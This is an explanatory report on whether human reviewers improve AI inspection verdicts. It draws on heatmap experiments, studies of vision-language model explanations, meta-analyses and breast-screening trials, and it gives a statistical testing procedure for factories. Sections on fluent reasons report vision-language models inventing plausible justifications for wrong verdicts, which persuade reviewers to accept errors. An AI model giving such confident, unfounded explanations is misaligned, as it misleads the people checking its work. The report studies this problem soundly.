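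The AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so the radiologists' correction rate had to be more than nine times their spoiling rate for review to raise accuracy. Without the heatmap it was 2.1 times, and by the formula, review lowered plain accuracy from 90% to 71%. With the heatmap it was 2.8 times, and accuracy fell to 79%. But the group with heatmaps had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI because it caught many more lesions.

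Compared with the AI alone, this group raised about five extra false alarms for each extra lesion it caught. That could be worthwhile if a false alarm leads only to a further scan. But lesions were far more common in the test than in a hospital. Senoner and colleagues put the rate of lung nodules at roughly one in 500 chest X-rays. If radiologists behaved the same way at that rate, they would raise more than 400 extra false alarms for each extra lesion they caught.

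The heatmap probably helped the Siemens workers more than the radiologists because the workers could check it. Faultless boards of one type look the same, so a worker can compare the bright patch with the same place in the reference picture and see whether a component is missing. Healthy chests differ, and a radiologist has no reference picture of the same chest without a lesion.

Another difference is that the heatmap for the boards highlighted places that differed from faultless boards, while the one for the X-rays highlighted regions that contributed strongly to the AI's prediction of a lesion. If a harmless shadow misled the AI, the heatmap would direct the radiologist to it too. This could explain why radiologists with heatmaps corrected fewer wrong verdicts.

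The board heatmap may even have shown faults that the score didn't reflect. The score summarises the similarity of the whole picture, so a small wrong component might hardly lower it but could still appear as a bright spot on the heatmap.

Both experiments lacked a group of experts working without AI, so they can't show whether AI improved the experts' performance. An online repeat of the Siemens task with 430 lay people included an unaided group. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% for unaided people, 81.4% for those given the score and 87.6% for those given the score and heatmap, so the score helped and the heatmap helped further. The AI alone was still eight points better than the best group.

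Lay people who saw heatmaps corrected 79.1% of the AI's wrong verdicts and overturned 4.8% of its right ones. The ratio of these two rates was about 16, well below the 39 needed for their review to improve accuracy. Factory workers who saw the same heatmaps had a ratio of 69, so the benefit seems to depend on knowing what a faulty board looks like.

### Fluent reasons for wrong verdicts

A VLM that gives its verdict first may make up a reason to fit that verdict. If it gives its reason first, an invented observation can lead it to the wrong verdict. No separate step checks the finished text against the picture, so the text can be confidently wrong, like GPT-5's description of the robot with a missing arm.

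VLMs sometimes report an object that isn't there because it usually appears in that kind of scene. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measured how much VLMs depend on an object's surroundings and on words in the picture. Models that depended more on words were more easily misled by handwritten stickers naming an absent object, and wrongly answered "yes" more often. Models that depended more on surroundings tended to report more absent objects in ordinary photographs. An inspection model with these tendencies might report a missing bolt as present because three others are in place, or because a label beside the empty hole names it. Its explanation could sound as natural as if the bolt were there.

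In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) produced such errors on purpose. They tested small models trained to answer questions about pictures and explain their answers, and removed the colour from some of the pictures. When asked the season in one of these, a model answered autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The picture had no colour, so the model must have guessed the green from what trees usually look like.

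The researchers then showed 160 people the original colour pictures with the models' answers, and half of the people also saw the models' reasons. On the grey-picture questions, where every answer was wrong, seeing the reasons raised the average rating of the models' competence from about 1.7 to 2.0 on a five-point scale. It also raised the rating of the models' ability to recognise colours from 1.7 to 2.2, although the models could not do this. The ratings stayed low because people could see that the answers were wrong.

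Researchers call a reason plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. For someone inspecting a part, how easy the reason is to check may matter more. "The second capacitor from the left is missing" is about as easy to check as a bright patch on a heatmap. To check "The board shows no irregularities", the reviewer has to search the whole board, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Reasons are therefore likely to help reviewers less with defects the model missed than with false alarms.

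A factory can't get the benefit of the Siemens heatmap just by asking a VLM to mark the flaw, because even models that flag most faulty items, such as GPT-5, often fail to locate the flaw. The boxes that EAGLE adds from a specialist detector are closer to what the Siemens workers saw.

### How written reasons affect people's decisions

Much of the early research on explanations used text. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer law-school admission test questions. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because most earlier studies had used a much stronger AI that would have done better alone than with a person's help.

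On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words behind the answer didn't improve their accuracy, which was 88%. The highlighting tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

The law-school questions came with written reasons instead of highlighted words. One of the researchers wrote an argument for each wrong option, in the same style as the argument for the right one. When the AI chose a wrong option, people who saw the argument for it did worse than people who saw only the AI's confidence. But on the book reviews, highlighting the words behind a wrong answer raised accuracy by five points. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because people could easily notice most of the AI's mistakes in the reviews.

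*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the closest of these experiments to inspection with a VLM. The researchers asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each. A small VLM, trained partly on explanations from radiology reports, suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia. Participants saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with a written reason for 20 and with both for 20. The researchers chose the X-rays so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

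Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw only the written reason were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. People agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave only a written reason, and an average of 63.8% of the time with the other displays.

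True statements in an explanation could make a wrong suggestion more convincing. Three radiologists rated how much of each written explanation was factually correct. When the suggestion was wrong but its explanation was comparatively accurate, people were about ten points more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. It is therefore risky to rely on the result from the game-testing experiment, where people did better than unaided testers when GPT-4o described the scene correctly but misjudged the fault.

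Combining the heatmap and the written reason worked best when a good explanation came with a right suggestion or a poor explanation came with a wrong one. In those cases, people were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. In the other cases, the combination seemed to lower accuracy by about four points. A reviewer at work can't know in advance whether the explanation's quality matches the suggestion.

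Participants preferred written reasons to heatmaps and thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate, although both were equally accurate. A company that asked its inspectors which display they preferred could therefore choose the one that misleads them more. Reading the reasons also took time. People spent 42.8 seconds on an X-ray with a written reason and 36.0 seconds on one without an explanation. The extra 6.8 seconds is more than the Siemens workers spent on a whole board.

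The results for heatmaps don't entirely agree with those from the radiologists. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, which used the same heatmap method, heatmaps looked good mainly in comparison with written reasons. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, also found both positive and negative effects among systems that explained their output or showed its uncertainty.

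### Persuasion and better checking

Showing the model's reasons can raise a reviewer's accuracy without helping them find any of the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 50% of its wrong verdicts but wrongly overrules 10% of its right ones. Accuracy after review is 86%. If persuasive reasons make the reviewer half as likely to overrule any verdict, they correct only 25% of the wrong verdicts but overrule only 5% of the right ones, and accuracy rises to 88%.

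The reasons appear to help, although the reviewer now catches only half as many of the model's errors. The share of wrong verdicts the reviewer corrects is still 5 times the share of right verdicts the reviewer spoils, and it must be more than 9 times that share for review to improve on the model. More persuasive reasons could raise this reviewer's accuracy only to the model's own 90%. To do better, the reasons must help the reviewer tell right verdicts from wrong ones, as the heatmap did at Siemens. A company that compares only overall accuracy with and without reasons can't tell whether the reasons did this or just persuaded the reviewer to accept more verdicts.

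Checking the model's reason before reviewers see it is one way to help them tell the difference. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn each reason into yes-or-no questions about the picture. A VLM then answered the questions from the picture, and the share of "yes" answers was the first score. For example, if the reason for answering "noon" was that the sun was overhead, the VLM would check whether the shadows in the photograph supported this.

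A second score measured how well the reason ruled out other answers. The reason for "noon" also mentioned a clock on a building but not the time it showed, so it supported "afternoon" almost as well. Similarly, if a model passed a circuit board and gave only its clean surface as the reason, that wouldn't rule out a missing component.

The participants had to decide whether a VLM's answer was right without seeing the picture, as a blind user would. On one set of questions, showing them the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 points compared with showing the reason alone, and made them 15.4 points less likely to accept a wrong answer. Telling them which details had passed or failed the check worked at least as well as showing the first score as a number.

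An inspector would probably gain less because they can look at the part. The scores were also a weak guide, since right answers averaged only 0.16 higher than wrong ones across the tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o did the checking and also gave some of the answers, so it could have confirmed its own mistakes, although He and colleagues got similar results with two smaller checking models.

People can also check a reason in parts. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of reviewing a VLM's description of a video clip: answering yes or no, marking wrong words, replacing them, or rewriting the text. Rewriting took longer but often gave better feedback. Models trained on rewritten text or on precise corrections to words were the most accurate, but yes-or-no answers also worked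 well and took much less effort.

Inspection provides another reason to let reviewers reject part of an explanation. GPT-5 reported cut-off pins on the solder-splashed part, and a reviewer who looked for them might have found none and passed the part. If the screen had separate questions for whether the reason was right and whether the part was sound, the reviewer could reject the reason without also reversing the verdict.

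## Pooled experiments and breast-screening trials on combining people and AI

Most experiments on AI advice and explanations test one task with a few dozen or a few hundred people, so a single result may not hold for other tasks or people. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. Hedges' g makes those results comparable by dividing the difference between two average scores by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

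If inspectors average 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 for a new tool means that inspectors who use it average 85%. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### Who is better alone

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers for experiments that had scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 effect sizes. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy.

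| Better alone | Effects | People with AI, against people alone | People with AI, against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

In the bottom row, the person always outperforms the AI, so both columns make the same comparison. The figures differ only because they come from different statistical models. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed these 121 effects separately, they got 0.39 for both.

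People gained more from a strong AI than from a weak one, but a strong AI also sets a higher score to beat. The table therefore doesn't show that people benefit more from a weak AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at knowing when to trust it. That may be true, but the split can't confirm it, because people who already outperform the AI achieve synergy with any gain.

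The effects also varied widely around the averages. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, 44% of the effects were positive, meaning that people with AI did better than both people alone and AI alone.

### How far the averages apply to inspection

Inspection usually requires a yes-or-no answer about an image. The review reports separate results for images and for yes-or-no answers, and they support different conclusions.

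| | Effects | Against people alone | Against AI alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 370 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| Tasks with images | 164 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Tasks with yes-or-no answers | 132 | 0.56 | −0.17 | −0.53 |

On image tasks, people with AI did about as well as the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.36). This is more encouraging than the overall average, but the image tasks included naming birds and classifying satellite pictures, which are quite unlike looking for a scratch. On yes-or-no tasks, people with AI did clearly worse than the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately, so their figures can't show whether the image result or the yes-or-no result is the better guide to inspection.

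In more than 95% of the reviewed AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The averages therefore reflect something close to human review of every item. They provide little evidence about the other arrangements a factory could choose, and they don't separate misses from false alarms.

### The 2026 update on generative AI

The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first review. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). They again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), but this estimate is based on only 171 effects from 54 experiments. Without eight outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20.

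Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments that scored the AI alone may also differ from the many that didn't. In both reviews, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone. This can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished, so the figures of 0.64 and 0.53 may be too high.

AI agents did nearly all the work on the update, from finding papers to copying their numbers. A second agent, built on a model from another company, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were about as small, so some errors probably remain.

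### Explanations and division of labour

In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference to synergy (g = −0.25 with them and −0.21 without). In the update, people improved more over working alone when the AI's output came with explanations, but the explanations could have had this effect just by persuading people to follow the AI.

Dividing the work looks more promising, but the evidence is thin. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. One of them, by Hemmer and colleagues, used deferral to classify images. Their model estimated how likely a person was to classify each image correctly, classified the image itself if its own confidence was higher, and otherwise sent it to a person. The combination was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

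In another of the three, AI-drafted summaries that people edited were slightly worse than summaries people wrote by themselves. The average effect across all three was positive (g = 0.22) but could easily be due to chance.

In the update, dividing the work between people and AI was also associated with larger gains, both over people alone and over whichever of the two did better alone. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

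### The Swedish screening trial

Breast screening provides a much larger test of AI-supported visual detection in ordinary practice. The AI systems are detectors built for breast X-rays, not VLMs. Screening finds about six cancers per 1,000 women, so cancers are as rare as defects on many production lines.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

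The first row of the table and the workload figure below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms, as a share of women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

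In the trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial ruled out a rise of more than 20% in these cancers, as it was designed to do.

The sensitivity figures count only known cancers. Adding the first two rows gives about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the standard group. Random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal, so the standard group probably had more undetected cancers. If so, standard reading caught less than 73.8% of cancers, and the AI group's true lead was larger. But some of the extra cancers in the AI group might never have caused harm, just as some defects would never bother a customer.

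### What the scores contribute

If nearly every examination had one or two readers, a 44% cut in workload means that about 12% had two. These were the examinations most likely to show cancer. On past examinations, the same version of the AI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found by screening and 45% of those found between screenings.

A factory could apply the same rule to a batch of 10,000 parts, 100 of them faulty. Suppose 80 of the faulty parts are among the 1,200 with the highest scores, each inspector catches 70% of the faulty parts they see, and the inspectors' errors are independent. The factory rejects a part if either inspector rejects it.

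| | Inspections | Faulty parts missed |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector for every part | 10,000 | 30 |
| A second inspector for the 1,200 highest scores | 11,200 | 13.2 |
| Two inspectors for every part | 20,000 | 9 |

The second inspector provides 80% of the possible benefit for 12% of the labour. But this arrangement still misses more faults than having two inspectors check every part, so the rule alone can't explain why the Swedish radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings. They probably found the extra cancers because the AI helped them detect suspicious areas, or because they looked harder at examinations with high scores.

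### Alerts after the radiologist's own reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged 57% of the examinations as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag before they began. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature showed where the problem might be and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

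With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3.

This is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it for the examinations tagged "normal" and switched to other software for the rest. The researchers, some of whom worked for the AI's maker, adjusted for this. Before adjustment, the figures per 1,000 were 6.4 and 6.0 for cancers, and 44.5 and 38.4 for callbacks. Other methods of adjustment gave similar results, but the finding that callbacks didn't rise holds only after adjustment.

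The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers without the alerts.

The 48% acceptance rate is high for people who had already decided, given how rarely the veterinary radiologists changed their minds. The German alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, only when the AI was highly confident, and they pointed to a place the radiologist could check. When the study appeared, it was still unknown how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also cancers.

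Reading the "normal" examinations achieved much less. In the AI group, radiologists called back 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or about 94 false alarms for each cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and callbacks would have been 15% lower.

A Spanish trial applied a similar idea by letting the AI clear low-risk examinations by itself. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. According to the trial's abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and workload fell by 64%. But callbacks rose by 15%, so the AI did not reduce false alarms.

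### AI alone against people with AI

Neither the Swedish nor the German study measured the AI alone, so they can show augmentation but not synergy.

In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier trial that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises, one radiologist and an AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The radiologist therefore added about 6% to the AI's detections, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. These ratios don't measure false alarms, and a radiologist might help more by reducing those.

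A British study found a larger advantage for AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system on 115,973 past examinations. The AI alone caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first person to read the images. It raised false alarms for 5.7% of healthy women, compared with 4.8% for the first reader. Both detection rates are low because the count includes cancers found up to 39 months later, many of which may not have been visible on the images.

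Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, then tested what happens when people review this system's verdicts. The AI replaced the second reader, and pairs of specialists settled its disagreements with the first reader. At one of the two centres, the specialists also reviewed cases that both readers had flagged.

| | Cancers caught | False alarms, as a share of healthy women |
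|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first reader or the AI | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| The same, after review | 49.2% | 3.2% |
| Two human readers, after review | 48.0% | 3.5% |

After review, reading with AI was about as accurate as using two human readers and took 36% to 44% less reading time. But review removed most of the AI's advantage in early detection. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that were later found between screenings, and only 8.8% were still flagged after review.

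The reviewers correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's false alarms and wrongly dismissed 93 cancers it had flagged, or about 25 false alarms for each cancer. By the same reasoning as for flagged parts, those decisions did more good than harm only if missing one of these cancers was less than about 25 times as bad as calling back a healthy woman. The original screening had also missed most of the 93 cancers.

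The AI's poor localisation probably contributed to these mistakes. Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's true position in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked only wrong places. A specialist who checked the marks would have found no cancer there. The AI also didn't use earlier X-rays of the same woman, and the specialists may have dismissed some cancers because they saw no change since her previous X-ray.

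People may be more likely to correct an AI than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from an AI as one from a person. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first. The AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, so the second readers had more to correct.

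### Why screening trials look better than laboratory experiments

The results differ partly because researchers make different comparisons. The gain in the Swedish trial was over people working without AI, and the meta-analyses also found that people improve with AI. Comparisons with AI alone are much less favourable to human review, in both screening and the laboratory.

The favourable trials aren't typical of all screening research either. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with just over a million examinations. AI-supported reading found 1.01 times as many cancers as two human readers and led to the same number of callbacks. Matching two readers with less work is valuable, but less impressive than the Swedish result.

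The way the programmes use AI probably matters too. In most laboratory experiments, people see the AI's verdict on every item and decide how much to trust it. Under the Swedish rule, the AI's score determines which examinations a second person reads. The German safety net alerts radiologists only when they have judged an examination normal and the AI has rated it suspicious with high confidence. Both give reviewers fewer chances to turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

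Wrong suggestions were also much more common in laboratory experiments such as the one by Dratsch and colleagues. Screening programmes have a further safeguard, since a group of radiologists usually discusses a suspicious case before calling the woman back.

### What a factory could copy

A factory could copy the Swedish rule fairly easily. The rule would cut inspections by 44% if two people now inspect each part, but increase them by 12% if only one does. The Korean study in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* is a closer match for a factory with one inspector per part, because only one radiologist reads each examination there. With AI, radiologists found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and callbacks did not change significantly.

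The safety net would also suit a production line. German radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on an examination with an alert. Even if an inspector spent that long on every alert, and 0.9% of parts triggered one, the alerts would add less than a second per part on average. The factory would need alerts that are rare and usually worth checking, as the German ones were.

A factory could not copy the AI settings used in breast screening. Kelly and colleagues chose the AI's threshold using images from around 2016, then ran the system silently at two screening services in 2023 and early 2024. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of the women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Newer X-ray machines were one likely cause of the high initial rates, and a new camera or lamp could have the same effect in a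 factory.

The detector is the hardest feature to copy. The German system learned from more than two million images, all of the same part of the body, and radiologists had outlined areas on more than 200,000 of them. A factory that changes products every few months can't collect anything comparable. A VLM doesn't need such a collection, but the Swedish rule works only if faulty items are concentrated among the highest scores. The stated confidence of the small VLMs that Yang, Han and colleagues tested would be a poor way to choose parts for a second inspection.

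## How to test whether review helps on a particular inspection line

Correction and spoiling rates depend on the model, the product and the reviewers. To find out whether review helps on its own line, a factory has to measure them there, with its own parts and inspectors.

### Setting up the test

The factory first needs a reference standard, a record of which items are really faulty. The model and the reviewers can't supply it, because the test is assessing their judgments. A single expert is not enough either, since inspectors often disagree about the same flaw. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft European rule on AI in drug manufacturing, suggests independent checks by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. To find out whether a casting has a crack, the factory can cut it open after the test. If a blemish is close to the permitted limit, several experts may have to compare it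 with a limit sample.

Under the draft, staff who develop the model should not have access to the test items. With a VLM, this rule is easy to break by accident. An engineer who keeps rewording the prompt until the model does well on the test pictures has fitted the prompt to those pictures, and the model will probably do worse on new ones. Taking a new photograph of a part already used in the test doesn't help much, because the prompt may already suit that part.

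The same items then go through inspection by people alone, by the model alone, and by people reviewing the model's verdicts. The model-alone results take almost no extra work to collect, because the software can record each verdict before a reviewer sees it. The game-testing experiment lacked model-alone results, so nobody can count how many verdicts the reviewers corrected and how many they changed from right to wrong.

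Comparing people with and without the model takes more planning, because an inspector who sees a part twice may remember it. One solution is to split the inspectors and the parts in half. Group A inspects the first half of the parts alone and reviews the model's verdicts on the second half, while group B does the opposite. Every part goes through both arrangements, but no inspector sees the same part twice. Half of each group should start with the model, so that practice and tiredness don't favour either arrangement.

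### Planting faults at a realistic rate

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so a test in which half the parts are faulty would overstate the share that reviewers catch in normal production. But at a 1% defect rate, 1,000 parts include only about ten faulty ones. The factory can get more by slipping known faulty parts into normal production over several weeks. Adding five a day to a line that inspects 1,000 parts a day raises the defect rate only from 1% to about 1.5%, and provides 100 planted faults in 20 working days.

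The reviewers must not know which parts the factory has planted. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), a guide for makers of injectable medicines, recommends marking faulty test containers with an invisible code, because inspectors would soon learn to recognise a legible number. The code also lets the factory find every planted part before anything ships. It must be invisible to the camera too, or the model might detect the code instead of the fault.

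Drug makers often use a separate test kit instead. According to Posset and colleagues, 10% to 20% of the containers in a kit should be faulty, and always less than 30%, because inspectors who see too many faults become more willing to reject containers. The kit should contain about as many containers as an inspector examines between breaks. Using a kit is much quicker than planting faults for weeks, but even 10% is far above the defect rate of most lines, so a kit probably underestimates how often inspectors miss faults in ordinary work.

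A kit also changes the mix of errors, so overall accuracy on the kit does not carry over to the line. A factory that uses a kit should measure misses and false alarms separately, then work out how many of each to expect at its real defect rate.

### Counting corrected and spoiled verdicts

Suppose a model judges 1,000 items and gets 40 wrong. Reviewers correct 30 of those errors but also change 12 right verdicts to wrong ones.

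| | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right after review | 948 | 30 |
| Wrong after review | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 960 | 40 |

Accuracy rises from 96.0% to 97.8%. The correction rate is 30 of 40, or 75%, and the spoiling rate is 12 of 960, or 1.25%. Their ratio is 60, well above the 24 needed for review to help a model with 96% accuracy.

The gain could still be luck. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks this using only the 42 items that review changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If review made no real difference, each change would be as likely to be a correction as a spoiled verdict, like the toss of a coin. The usual formula is:

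(corrected − spoiled)² ÷ (corrected + spoiled) = (30 − 12)² ÷ 42 = 7.7

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. An exact coin-toss calculation gives about a 0.8% chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12, in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy runs from about 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points. If the reviewers had corrected only 20 errors, accuracy would still have risen, but a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would happen by chance about 22% of the time.

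A convincing result for accuracy can hide an unconvincing one for misses. If ten of the 1,000 items were faulty, the errors might break down like this:

| | Model alone | Removed by review | Added by review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| False alarms | 37 | 29 | 10 | 18 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. Review removed one miss and added two, but three changes are too few to show whether it increases misses. McNemar's test can't reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six changes, even if they all go the same way.

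With 100 faulty items and the same rates, review would remove ten misses and add 20, which could still be chance (p = 0.10). With 200 faulty items, it would remove 20 and add 40, which would be hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.01). A factory concerned mainly with misses should therefore base the size of its test on the number of faulty items, not the total number of items.

Adding reviewers does not make up for having too few items. If ten people review the same 1,000 items, their 10,000 verdicts are not independent, because everyone faces the same 40 model errors. The Siemens experiment had this problem, since each worker had only the same five wrong verdicts to correct. It is still worth using several reviewers and checking each person's results separately, because the pooled results of a mostly careful group can hide one person who changes dozens of right verdicts to wrong ones.

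### How drug makers compare machines with people

Makers of injectable medicines have formally compared machine and manual inspection for more than 40 years. Their usual method comes from Knapp and Kushner's *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures* (1980). The same inspector may reject a container on one pass and accept it on the next, so the method treats each container as having a probability of rejection.

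A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug maker LEO Pharma applied the method at a factory in Vernouillet, France. Staff prepared a kit in which 10% of the containers held a particle, such as a fibre or a bit of glass, steel, plastic or rubber seal. Five inspectors each examined the kit ten times, which gave 50 verdicts on every container. Containers rejected at least 70% of the time went into the "reject zone", those rejected between 30% and 70% of the time went into a grey zone, and the rest went into an acceptance zone.

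The machine then inspected the same kit 50 times. To qualify, its average rejection rate for containers in the reject zone, the only zone that counted, had to be at least as high as the inspectors'.

A small made-up kit shows what this can lead to:

| Fault in the container | People reject it | Machine rejects it | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large piece of glass | 98% | 100% | Yes |
| Piece of rubber seal | 84% | 92% | Yes |
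| Long fibre | 72% | 60% | Yes |
| Small steel particle | 46% | 96% | No |
| Tiny plastic particle | 10% | 88% | No |

The machine fails because it rejects the three containers that count 84.0% of the time on average, while people reject them 84.7% of the time. Across all five containers, the machine rejects 87% of the time and people 62%. The other two containers, which hold small particles, don't count, so the machine would get the same score if it never rejected them.

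Using inspectors' judgments as the reference standard makes some sense for medicines. Posset and colleagues define a visible particle as one that people can detect reliably, with a probability of at least 70%, so a speck that inspectors usually overlook hardly counts as a fault. But a crack in a brake part is just as dangerous whether or not people tend to see it. For faults like this, the reference standard has to come from a more accurate method than human visual inspection. Otherwise, faults that the model finds and inspectors miss won't be counted as correct detections.

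The method is also slightly biased against the machine because LEO Pharma used the same 50 human verdicts to choose the containers and to score the people. A container that people reject 65% of the time in the long run has roughly one chance in four of being rejected in at least 70% of 50 inspections, and if it is, that inflated rate goes into the human average. Scoring people on a fresh round of inspections would remove this bias.

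The criterion doesn't count false alarms, so a machine that rejected everything would pass. The factory needs a separate limit on false alarms. For human inspectors, Posset and colleagues suggest that a candidate should reject at most 5% to 10% of sound containers in a qualifying test.

The machine can also reject a defective container for the wrong reason. LEO Pharma's product contains harmless air bubbles, so its staff reviewed the saved images to check that the machine had reacted to the particle and not to a bubble. The first trials produced about 4,000 image sequences to review, so the staff looked for a way to reduce the number of runs.

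Tables by Knapp and Abramson give a constant based on how well the people and the machine perform. Dividing it by the number of containers in the reject zone and rounding up gives the number of runs needed. If both reject 88% on average, the constant is 914, so 80 containers need 12 runs and 30 containers need 31. If both reject only 75%, 80 containers need 21 runs.

Repeated runs also make sense for VLMs, since many can give different answers to the same picture. But a Knapp and Kushner test compares the machine with people working alone. If the factory tests the model and its reviewer together on the kit, a pass shows only that the pair can replace manual inspection. To learn whether the reviewer adds anything, the factory also needs the model's score without the reviewer.

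The guide by Posset and colleagues also advises against inspecting rejected containers again, which would rule out ordinary review of flagged items. It makes an exception for unclear results, which can go to a "grey channel". For example, if the camera image doesn't show whether a container holds a bubble or a particle, the container can rest until any bubbles disappear and then go to another inspection.

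### Auditing the items that pass

A line's performance may change in the six months after a test before launch. The factory can keep checking it by thoroughly examining a random sample of passed items. If a share p of the passed items is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains no faulty items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if none of the n items is faulty, the factory can be 95% confident that the faulty share of its passed items is below about 3/n.

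This rule gives the limits already mentioned for deferral, 1% with a sample of 300 and 0.1% with a sample of 3,000. These limits apply to the share of passed items that are faulty, so a model can meet a low limit and still miss a large share of the faults. In the earlier batch of 10,000 parts, the model caught 95 faulty parts and passed 9,410 others. The table shows the conclusions each sample could support about many batches like that one.

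| | 300 items | 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty share of passed items, if the sample has no faults | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
| The same, if the sample has one fault | Below 1.6% | Below 0.16% |
| Missed faults per batch, if the sample has no faults | Up to 94 | Up to 9 |
| Lowest sensitivity consistent with that | 50% | 91% |

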